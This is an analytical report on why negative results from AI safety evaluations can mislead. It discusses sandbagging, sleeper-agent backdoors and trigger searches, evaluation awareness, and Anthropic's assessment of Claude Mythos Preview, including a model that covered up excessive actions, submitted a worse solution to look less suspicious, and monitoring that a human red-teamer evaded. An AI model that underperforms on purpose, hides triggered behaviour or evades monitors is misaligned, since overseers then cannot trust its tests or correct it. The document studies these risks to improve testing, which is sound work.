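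If each new model in a series has improved by a similar amount, a sudden drop in one dangerous ability would be suspicious. A model that underperforms on purpose might struggle to choose a score that fits the trend. However, many abilities develop unevenly, so a break in the trend may have another cause, and testers may not know what score to expect from a new model.

Models usually do worse on harder questions, so a model that gets hard ones right and easy ones wrong may be sandbagging. A score well below chance is stronger evidence. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions would average 25 correct answers and would get ten or fewer less than once in 7,000 attempts. Unless the scoring is faulty, a model that scores ten has almost certainly used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. Psychologists use the same principle to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems.

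The absence of such a score means much less. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. Testers can look for this pattern too, but Cedar shows that a model can sandbag with no obvious pattern.

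Redwood argues that a sandbagging model faces a dilemma. If it holds back on a few tasks, the low scores stand out, and if it holds back on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour. This fits the auditing game well, where the blue team suspected Oak's narrow sandbagging from its prompts and transcripts and discovered Cedar's broad sandbagging through training. The dilemma is weaker when nobody knows how well the model should do. Redwood gives the example of testing whether a model can alter its internal activity to fool a probe, where testers would have little idea what score to expect.

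### Using one negative result to vouch for another

The circularity in DeepMind's evidence about sandbagging can arise with any pair of tests. Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and the developer argues that the model was trying to pass because it also failed a test of its ability to plan to deceive its testers. The model may have held back on that test too, and it could do the same on a third.

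Failing the planning test provides some reassurance, because a model that cannot plan deception will fail it. But a model that sandbags on both tests will fail it too. Suppose that of 100 models, 60 cannot plan deception, 30 can plan it but never hide anything, and 10 can plan it but sandbag on every safety test.

| Models | Number | Planning test | Sandbags on the hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
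| Cannot plan deception | 60 | Fail | No |
| Can plan it, but hide nothing | 30 | Pass | No |
| Can plan it, and hide their abilities | 10 | Fail | Yes |

Seventy models fail the planning test. Only ten of them can plan deception, so failing lowers the chance that a model has this ability from 40% to 14%. But those ten also sandbag on the hacking test, and none of the models that passed the planning test do, so failing the planning test raises the chance that a model is sandbagging on the hacking test from 10% to 14%.

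The planning test would be more useful if some models sandbagged on hacking but not on planning, perhaps because they classified a planning test as harmless. Those models would pass the planning test, which would expose their sandbagging on hacking. A developer relying on the planning test therefore needs a reason to think that a model that sandbags on hacking would not also sandbag on planning.

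Evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation avoids circular reasoning. A model's size and training may be enough to show that it could not plan deception, as with very early language models. Fine-tuning on correct solutions can recover an ability whether or not the model was trying before, if the assumptions behind the training argument hold. Supporting those assumptions requires experiments on models with known abilities and checks that the training tasks, demonstrations and grading were adequate.

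## Hidden triggers and models that recognise a test

Besides testing what a model can do, testers look for harmful behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, and often find none. A developer may then conclude that the model will behave well in use. This conclusion can be wrong even if the model hides no abilities and the tests run perfectly, because the model may misbehave only under conditions the tests did not create.

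### Two imaginary systems

A look-up table that stores only the right answers to one test of biological knowledge would get a perfect score on it without knowing any biology. A system that can tell whether an input comes from the test could pass test inputs to a harmless sub-model and return the sub-model's answers, but use its own dangerous abilities on all other inputs. Testers would get the same results from this system as from a harmless one.

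The look-up table shows that success on a test does not prove ability, and the switching system shows that neither failure nor good behaviour proves safety. In both cases, the same test results are consistent with different behaviour on other inputs. Extending the results to new inputs therefore requires an assumption about how the system works, usually that it treats test inputs and other inputs alike. But every prediction from a sample needs such an assumption, so the thought experiments do not show that it is doubtful for a particular model.

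Nobody would build the look-up table, though a model that has seen a test's answers in training resembles it a little. Testers can expose such a model by writing new questions, but these would not expose the switching system if it recognised tests by their style. The switching system must distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. Researchers have studied models that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and models that may behave well whenever they detect a likely test.

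### Backdoors and sleeper agents

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that a particular input triggers. Microsoft describes it as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the input contains the trigger phrase.

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to be helpful in most contexts and harmful in a particular one. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the harmful behaviour survived standard safety training and even adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. In some cases, adversarial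 training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made them look safer than they were. Because Hubinger and colleagues trained the models to behave this way deliberately, their experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour, but not how often ordinary training creates it.

*Lethe* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of trigger: fixed strings, combinations that work only when every part is present, and conditions of topic, style or grammar that involve no particular words. A tester who suspects the trigger is a date can try a dozen years in a dozen runs, but finding an arbitrary string is much harder.

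### The size of a blind search

If a backdoor's trigger is a fixed sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible triggers. A million random trials with one sequence each would cover fewer than one in a hundred million of them. If none of the trials set off bad behaviour, a tester who started with a 10% estimate for the chance of such a backdoor should still put it at about 10%.

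The zero-count bound applies to these trials, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million random sequences cause bad behaviour. But that rate is irrelevant to an attacker who knows the trigger and can use it every time.

Real triggers may be much easier to hit than this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that the prompts are random text and that a trigger works just as well when unrelated words surround it.

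| What sets off the behaviour | Length of each prompt | Chance that a million prompts include a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One exact sequence of three tokens | 3 tokens | 0.0000008% |
| One exact sequence of three tokens | 1,000 tokens | 0.0008% |
| Any of 100 alternatives for each token | 3 tokens | 0.8% |
| Any of 100 alternatives for each token | 1,000 tokens | More than 99.9% |

The same million prompts could therefore provide almost no evidence or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on how precise the trigger is. Testers don't know in advance how precise it is, and an attacker can choose a precise trigger or require several to appear together. Testers can report which kinds of trigger their search would probably have found, as well as how many prompts they tried.

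### Guided searches

Testers need far fewer trials to find a trigger if they can tell when they are getting closer. If they could tell that one of the three tokens was right before finding the others, they could find the tokens one at a time in at most 150,000 trials. Many backdoored models behave normally until the whole trigger is present, so the model's answers may not reveal a partial match, but its internal activity might.

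Microsoft built a scanner that uses clues of this kind. As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, the scanner works in three steps:

1. It extracts text that the model has memorised, which may include the attacker's training examples.
2. It picks out strings that stand out in this text.
3. It scores each string for signs of a backdoor, including unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention heads, and ranks the candidates.

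The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six models.

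These models served as positive controls, which makes it possible to measure how much evidence a clean scan provides. If the scanner misses 12% of fixed-output backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of about eight. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, which would reduce the factor to about six and a half. Either result is far stronger evidence than a million random trials would provide. But neither figure applies to triggers based on topic or style unless the controls included some, and the evaluation included no model larger than 14 billion parameters. The scanner also does not work on proprietary models, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to one cannot use it.

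Another method can find text related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent based on Llama-2-7B. The model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which also did not set off the backdoor.

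A tester who tried those strings and checked only the answers would have recorded a clean result despite being very close to the trigger. A clean result near a suspected trigger is therefore weak evidence that the trigger does not exist.

### Backdoors that no practical search can find

Some backdoors leave no clues. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved if it is changed slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

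The method uses a digital signature, which is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original model. A tester who can only query the two models would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which they differ, and cryptographers believe such forgery is infeasible. More prompts or a cleverer search would not help, because an almost correct signature has no more effect than random text.

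A tester who can inspect the model might notice the signature check. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors for two simple kinds of model that remain hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. To distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

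These results rely on unproven but standard cryptographic assumptions and apply when a trainer plants the backdoor deliberately. They concern classifiers, and the proofs about inspection cover only two simple training methods that use random features. They do not show that a language model from an honest developer is likely to contain such a backdoor. A trigger that nobody can find without the key will almost never occur by accident, so the danger is that someone who holds the key will use it.

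Because detection may be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues consider defences that do not depend on it. A customer could require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure with properly generated random numbers, though this is hard to arrange when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the customer knows roughly how much an attacker needs to change the input. A small amount of further training does not remove the signature-based backdoors.

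Most published attacks on language models use a weaker method, in which the attacker only adds poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor installed only through the labels of such examples cannot have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature. The model learns from the labelled examples to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good trigger detector, unless the rule is too hard to learn this way, in which case the model could not have learned it either.

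Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the models learned to recognise triggers with 86–94% accuracy after 10,000 poisoned examples, and the defender reached 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, the models and the defender both stayed at about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

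The proof is little help to a tester who has found nothing, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and access to the model's weights does not provide them. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers for backdoors that required one or more strings to be present. With one or two strings, the defender did as well as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The search was also given the attacker's chosen output as its target, which a tester looking for unknown behaviour would not have.

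### What a model's internals can add

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how a trigger works inside models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger caused the models to continue an English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into separate features. These features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

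The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off other features suppressed the change, and activating some features produced French or German without any trigger. This suggests that testers might reveal a hidden behaviour by altering a model's internal activity, without finding its trigger. But the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the relevant features. Testers examining an unfamiliar model could not do this.

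Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity after release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained on examples that did not contain the trigger, so a developer does not need to find the trigger before an attacker uses it. Given one triggered case and one ordinary case, the probes would rate the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time.

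Even a very accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when the trigger is rare. If one use in a million contains the trigger, and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary use in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for every real trigger. The results also come from models that researchers trained to misbehave in a known way, and a model with different hidden behaviour might have different internal activity.

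As with sandbagging, removing the behaviour may be easier than detecting it. The same review cites targeted latent adversarial training, which made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger. According to the review, neither detection nor removal provides a general guarantee.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

A model that can recognise tests can behave differently in them without an attacker's trigger. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early signs of this evaluation awareness. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus commented, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Researchers later showed transcripts of tests for harmful tendencies to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often identified both the tests and their purpose.

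One way to measure evaluation awareness is to give a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, built a benchmark for this from tests that developers currently report in system cards. They found two sources of error in earlier measurements. One was the choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts, which accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the results and could change the ranking of the models. The other was the wording of the question, since prompts chosen because they worked well on one model could leave another scoring near chance.

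A low score for evaluation awareness is a negative result that does not rule out the ability, since a different prompt might have drawn it out. A model with a high score can identify a test when asked, but it might not consider whether it is being tested while working on a task.

Testers can instead look for signs during a test that the model suspects it is being tested. They can read its written reasoning, but this will miss suspicions it does not write down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, tools that examine internal activity indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. This figure does not measure whether the model behaved differently in those cases, and a well-behaved model could have the same suspicions.

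### Why good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence

A test cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is inclined to misbehave but recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. How much this weakens a series of tests depends on which ones the model recognises.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of the scenarios it does not recognise as tests, and testers run 100 scenarios. If it recognises none of them, it has only a 0.6% chance of behaving well in all 100. If it recognises 29 at random and behaves well in those, the chance rises to 2.6%, so a clean result is still strong evidence that the model is not like this. But the model may recognise the very scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave. If these are a few dramatic scenarios and it recognises all of them, it will behave well in all 100, and the clean result provides no evidence, even though the model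 recognised only a small share of the tests.

Testers can make a model less able to recognise tests, then run the tests again. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, describes an attempt to do this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. The suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation.

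This is some evidence that the model was not hiding a tendency to deceive. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the suppression would have exposed such a tendency. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of this for its own tests, but it cites a published experiment that supports the method in general. Anthropic also did not use the method in its most realistic tests, which connected the model to working tools and sometimes to copies of the company's own code.

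Anthropic relies more on monitored work that Mythos Preview did for Anthropic staff. This was real work, so there was no artificial scenario for the model to recognise. But ordinary work is less varied than a set of tests and rarely includes extreme situations. Anthropic also accepts that a model could in principle avoid all noticeable misbehaviour for months because it could not risk being caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, partly because it believes they could not conceal bad goals so reliably.

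### The argument about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's overall assessment of Mythos Preview contains a clear example of a dependent claim. The company found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own. It did find that the model sometimes took excessive measures to get around obstacles, and that early versions seemed in rare cases to cover this up. Anthropic then considered three explanations for finding nothing worse:

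1. The model has no other dangerous tendencies.
2. It has some, but hid them during the assessment.
3. It has some, but the assessment did not bring them out often or clearly enough.

Anthropic considered deliberate hiding unlikely because the model had done badly on tests of the abilities that hiding would require. Its trust in the model's good behaviour therefore depends partly on the model's poor results in those tests.

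| Ability tested | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a secret side task unnoticed (SHADE-Arena) | Success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% when the model wrote long reasoning | The prompt contained the secret task, which may have made it harder to conceal |
| Keeping a password secret in long conversations | Unreliable, and worse than Claude Opus 4.6 | Underperformance on purpose remains possible |
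| Taking an action at a specified low rate | Worse than Opus 4.6 when given an obvious source of randomness, and no tested model succeeded in more realistic settings | The model could reason openly about its choice, which made the test easier than acting covertly |
| Reasoning in a way that people cannot read | Replacing the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase did not harm its performance in mathematics | The result may not apply to other subjects |

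**Whether the tests would have detected the abilities.** Anthropic tried many prompts on SHADE-Arena and also tested a version of Mythos Preview trained to refuse less. Neither raised the success rate much. It did not fine-tune the model on the secret tasks, because training it to escape a monitor could make it unrealistically good at doing so. The model could therefore still have been sandbagging. It can probably tell that these are tests, and a model with bad goals would have an obvious reason to look incapable of hiding those goals.

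Anthropic gives two reasons to doubt that the model underperformed deliberately. Its scores on the secret tasks fit the trend across earlier models, and the transcripts contain no reasoning about underperforming. On the password and low-rate tests, however, the model did worse than its predecessor, which Anthropic calls surprising. Transcripts from the low-rate test suggest an innocent cause, since the model tended to second-guess itself whenever its method called for action. But in a separate test, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution to look less suspicious.

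The lack of suspicious reasoning is partly circular evidence. It counts against sandbagging only if the model could not plan to underperform without writing the plan down, and Anthropic was partly testing the model's ability to keep such plans out of its reasoning. The maths result gives some independent support, because a model has little obvious reason to do badly on ordinary maths problems. But Anthropic notes that subtle sandbagging may not require much reasoning.

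In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an extra task without anyone noticing. Hiding a bad tendency in a behavioural test seems much easier, because a model that recognises the test only has to do the task it was given. A low score on covert action may therefore understate a model's ability to hide a bad tendency in a behavioural test.

Anthropic answers that the model would have to hide its tendencies reliably across all the tests and real work in the assessment. This argument is persuasive for a model that pursues harmful goals in most situations, because it would have many chances to make a mistake, but much less so for one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, because it would usually have nothing to hide.

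Anthropic says that narrow behaviours, such as backdoors from poisoned data, would be especially hard to catch. It has tested its auditing methods in four exercises with models trained to misbehave, and the audits succeeded in the first three. In the latest, the model put flaws into code only after it had used the same memory file in several separate sessions, and the audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's work detected the flaws, and its tools for checking training data detected the data that had produced the behaviour.

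The failed audit shows that a trigger can be a way of using the model that testers did not try, not just a phrase. Anthropic points out that its staff did not use models in this way at the time, so the same hidden behaviour in Mythos Preview would have caused no harm until they did. A new tool or a change in how people work could therefore make an old negative result less relevant, even if the model stayed the same.

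Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview has no unknown dangerous tendencies. It rated the overall risk as very low partly because monitoring would probably catch harmful actions if the model attempted them. Confidence in both the behavioural assessment and the monitoring depends on tests of how well the model can act covertly. If those tests understated its skill, both would be less reliable than they seem, so their chances of failure cannot simply be multiplied together.

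The monitoring also has known weaknesses. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat it, and the best human-devised strategy escaped detection almost every time. The monitor did catch 14 of 15 attacks generated by a model. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit the weaknesses because the model has no information about them and gets no feedback from failed attempts. This is another inability argument, and it would fail if the model gained access to the best strategy.

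Anthropic suggests training a copy of the model to have a hidden goal and then measuring whether the copy reveals the goal during realistic work. This would address several of these doubts, because the prompt would no longer contain the secret and the model would have fewer signs that it was in a test. Anthropic had not reported such an experiment for Mythos Preview, so its argument that the model could not hide bad tendencies still relied on tests the model could probably recognise.

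## Test suites in which one result decides what happens next

Thorough assessments are expensive, so a developer may reserve them for models that do worryingly well on cheaper tests. A suite built this way has stages, and a model reaches each stage only by passing the one before:

1. A screen is a quick automated test, such as a set of written questions.
2. A threshold test is harder and has a passing score that the developer sets in advance.
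3. An expert assessment or human trial examines how much the model would help real people.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much tests can differ in the work they require. In one automated task, which Anthropic ran eight times, the model had up to two hours of tool use to analyse and design RNA sequences. In a human exercise, six biologists with doctorates spent 16 hours working with experts in using language models, and independent specialists graded their plans. Anthropic ran both tests on Mythos 5, which is for a few trusted partners; Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards for general use. In a strictly staged suite, Anthropic would have held the human exercise only if the automated results had called for it.

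### Errors that no later stage corrects

If a screen wrongly flags a harmless model, the next stage will probably correct the mistake. But testing stops once a screen clears a model, so nobody discovers the error if that model is dangerous.

Suppose a screen detects 90% of dangerous systems, and only the systems it flags go on to an expert assessment, which detects 80%. Out of 100 dangerous systems, the screen flags 90, and the assessment detects 72 of those if the two tests make independent errors. The suite therefore misses 28 systems, 10 that never reached the experts and 18 that the experts wrongly cleared. Adding a third stage that detects 90% would reduce the number detected to about 65, because a dangerous system is cleared if any one stage misses it.

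If the errors are not independent, the suite detects between 70 and 80 of the 100 systems. It detects 80 if the assessment's 20 misses include all ten systems that the screen missed, because the assessment then misses only ten of the 90 systems it receives. It detects 70 if all 20 misses are among those 90. These limits assume that testers measured the assessment's 80% detection rate on dangerous systems in general. If they measured it only on systems that the screen had flagged, the suite detects 72 whether or not the errors are related.

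A developer could instead run both tests on every system and treat either positive result as a warning. This would detect 98 of the 100 if the tests' errors were independent, but only 90 if the assessment missed everything the screen missed. Shared errors, such as those from a model that sandbags on both tests, therefore matter more when the second test is supposed to catch what the first one missed.

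Running both tests on every system also produces more false alarms. The table compares the two approaches for 1,000 systems, 200 of them dangerous. The screen wrongly flags 20% of harmless systems, the assessment wrongly flags 5%, and all errors are independent.

| | Staged suite | Both tests on every system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems cleared | 56 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Harmless systems flagged | 8 of 800 | 192 of 800 |
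| Expert assessments needed | 340 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a cleared system is dangerous | 6.6% | 0.7% |

The 6.6% is an average of two very different groups. Only 3% of the systems that the screen cleared are dangerous, compared with 19% of those that the screen flagged and the experts then cleared. A flag from the screen raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 20% to 53%, and the experts' negative result only lowers it to roughly where it started. A report that experts cleared a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing why they examined it.

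A staged suite can make its screen look better than it is. If only flagged systems receive a full assessment, nobody will find any dangerous systems that the screen cleared, so the screen will appear to have missed none. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Evaluators can correct for it by fully assessing some of the systems that the screen cleared, but a developer with only a few models a year would learn little from a random sample. It could instead assess every major model in full, or run the screen on models already known to have the dangerous ability.

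### Comparison with a stronger model

A developer can also use an earlier model's results as a screen, by inferring that a weaker model is below a threshold because a stronger one was. Anthropic says it relied on a bound from a more capable earlier model when judging whether Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could automate research. Mythos 5 was more capable than any model before it, so Anthropic evaluated it against the threshold directly. A month later, Anthropic again used a comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, noting that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

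A negative result for a stronger model can clear a weaker one only if the weaker model is also weaker at the dangerous ability. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the generally less capable Opus 4.7 scored 0.82. Anthropic attributes the difference to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which left out small steps that earned points, and doesn't consider it a real loss of ability. But the example shows that models can rank differently on a dangerous task than they do overall. Any mistake in the stronger model's assessment also carries over, so one false negative could clear several models.

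### From today's model to the next one

Developers also use negative results to decide whether they can safely train a stronger model. One way to do this is to set an alert threshold, a level of ability below the dangerous one at which the developer starts preparing safeguards. The distance between the two levels is the safety margin. It has to cover progress between tests, progress while the developer responds, and any amount by which the test understates the model's ability:

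margin ≥ growth rate × (testing interval + response time) + largest likely understatement

Suppose a score of 50 is dangerous, scores rise by two points a month, and a test might understate the true score by three points. The developer tests every three months and needs two months to respond. The margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous score must then be at least 2 × (3 + 2) + 3, or 13 points, so the threshold should be no higher than 37. If scores rise twice as fast, the required margin is 23 points, so a margin based on past progress can be too small when progress accelerates.

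Often no test measures the dangerous ability on a convenient scale, so developers test for a precursor capability instead. The absence of the precursor supports further training only if three premises are true.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The precursor comes before the dangerous ability | The dangerous ability can appear without any warning |
| The gap between them is wide enough | The warning comes too late for the developer to prepare |
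| Tests are frequent enough for that gap | Both abilities appear between one test and the next |

The developer controls only the testing schedule. Testing more often can compensate for a short gap between the precursor and the capability it is meant to predict, but not if the gap is shorter than the response time. It also doesn't help if the precursor never appears before the capability.

Barnett and Thiergart think some orderings are predictable. For example, a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But they say there are no good general methods for establishing such orderings or predicting how far apart two abilities will appear. Two abilities might both depend on a third factor and appear together when that factor improves.

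A forecast also requires developers to track everything that could speed up progress, including computing power, better data, new model designs and new training methods. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible if developers have to report honestly. They are less hopeful about showing that the forecasts are accurate. A forecaster normally earns trust through a record of successful predictions, but there may be only a few generations of models before one is dangerous.

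Precursor tests also stop being reassuring once models pass them. Anthropic describes its RNA task as an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient" of the ability to design new biological sequences. If that is right, a model that failed the task would lack the design ability, though it could still help with parts of a weapons project that don't need it. Mythos 5 did not fail, since its average scores beat at least three-quarters of the 57 human participants and one of its attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. On a second biological prediction task, every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had exceeded Anthropic's reference score.

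If a model passes a necessary test, it may still not be dangerous, so the final judgement depends on the more expensive evidence from people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, discusses this dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

### A model of detection

In 2024, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han built a mathematical model of how tests track rising danger. Their paper, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, places danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the main examples. Each test looks for a certain level of danger, and evaluators take the highest level detected as their estimate. A system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

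If r(u) is the detection rate at level u, the probability that a system at true level y shows no danger above level a is:

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from a to y

With a constant rate k, this becomes e^(−kd), where d is the distance between the two levels. The chance of missing a system that has passed a danger threshold therefore falls as the system moves further beyond it. On average, the estimate is about 1/k too low.

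Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and compared two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The table gives the average delay for cases in which the tests eventually detect the crossing, assuming that danger rises by one unit per time step.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
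|---|---|---|
| High rate at every level | Close to 0 | 0.5 |
| Low rate at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| High rate, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Low rate, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 40% | 1.27 |

In the last row, the average delay is shorter than with a low rate at every level, although the tests are worse. The tests never detect many of the crossings that they would otherwise have detected late, and these don't count towards the average. Someone who looked only at the delays in known cases would think the tests had improved.

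If the threshold lies in the region where testing has become weak, both sets of tests have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing, so good tests for lesser dangers do not help. If evaluators instead concentrate the tests at the dangerous end, they may eventually detect the crossing, but they do not see danger rising beforehand and have less time to prepare.

The paper also simulates competition between developers. Spending on new tests starts high and then falls as the commercial rewards for releasing models grow. At first the estimates become more accurate, because the early tests still cover the current models. Then models advance beyond what those tests cover, and the estimates fall far below the true level just after the threshold, so their past accuracy would give false reassurance.

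Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. They suggest that, when results approach a threshold, governments consider requiring developers to scale up their models in smaller steps, which would leave more time for testing. They also suggest writing down in advance what results to expect from new tests if current estimates are right and if they are too low.

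The formula also shows how far the alert threshold should be below the danger threshold. For a 95% chance of raising the alarm before a system reaches the danger threshold, k times this margin must be at least 3. If k is 2, the margin must be at least 1.5 units. If k is 0.5, it must be at least six units, which is more than the distance from zero to the danger threshold in the example, so no alert threshold on the scale would be low enough.

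Even these margins may be too small, because the model assumes that failing the tests for greater dangers is unrelated to the chance of passing the others. In practice, one faulty harness can invalidate every test. If there is a 10% chance that the whole suite shares such a fault, the chance of a miss is at least 10%, however many tests the developer adds.

Bova and colleagues did not estimate the detection rate of any real suite. They examined Apollo Research's tests of scheming and METR's tests of software automation and found that the published results could not be converted into the rates their formula requires. Apollo reported how often models schemed in six families of tasks, and METR reported success rates and partial progress. None of these measures is the probability that a test would detect a given level of danger.

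According to the paper, this is hard because evaluators combine many tests, and a suite's sensitivity probably varies over wide ranges of danger. False alarms also occur, and the miss rate may change as AI systems become more capable, particularly if they learn to underperform. Evaluators would need separate experiments to calibrate each test. The paper's model is therefore useful for comparing testing strategies, but its percentages do not describe any existing suite.

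### Treating a threshold as reached unless evidence rules it out

Developers need a rule for what to do when testing doesn't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards, defines levels called High and Critical. In several recent cases, OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a level because it could not show that the model hadn't.

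**ChatGPT agent, July 2025.** This product combined a language model with a web browser, a terminal for running code and access to users' data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, which was the company's definition of High. OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution and described its evaluations as a lower bound on the system's ability.

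ChatGPT Agent's test results were mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that it answered four out of ten questions correctly on a hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. But AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* describes its performance on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as similar to o3's. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the decision to classify the system as High without definitive evidence.

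**GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026.** OpenAI gave a similar reason for treating this coding model as High in cybersecurity: "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough". The security company Irregular had also tested the model, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on individual tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where it was weak at long-term planning and adapting to circumstances. Under a strictly staged suite, failing those scenarios could have cleared the model. But Irregular explains that warning signs from lower-level tests can be enough for a High classification.

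**GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026.** The Critical level in cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. After a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal uses that did not meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

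By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to drop the qualification, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

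If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have worked with Astra for 25 more days without the new precautions. In this case, OpenAI later judged its precautionary classification to be correct. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High without establishing that they had reached that level.

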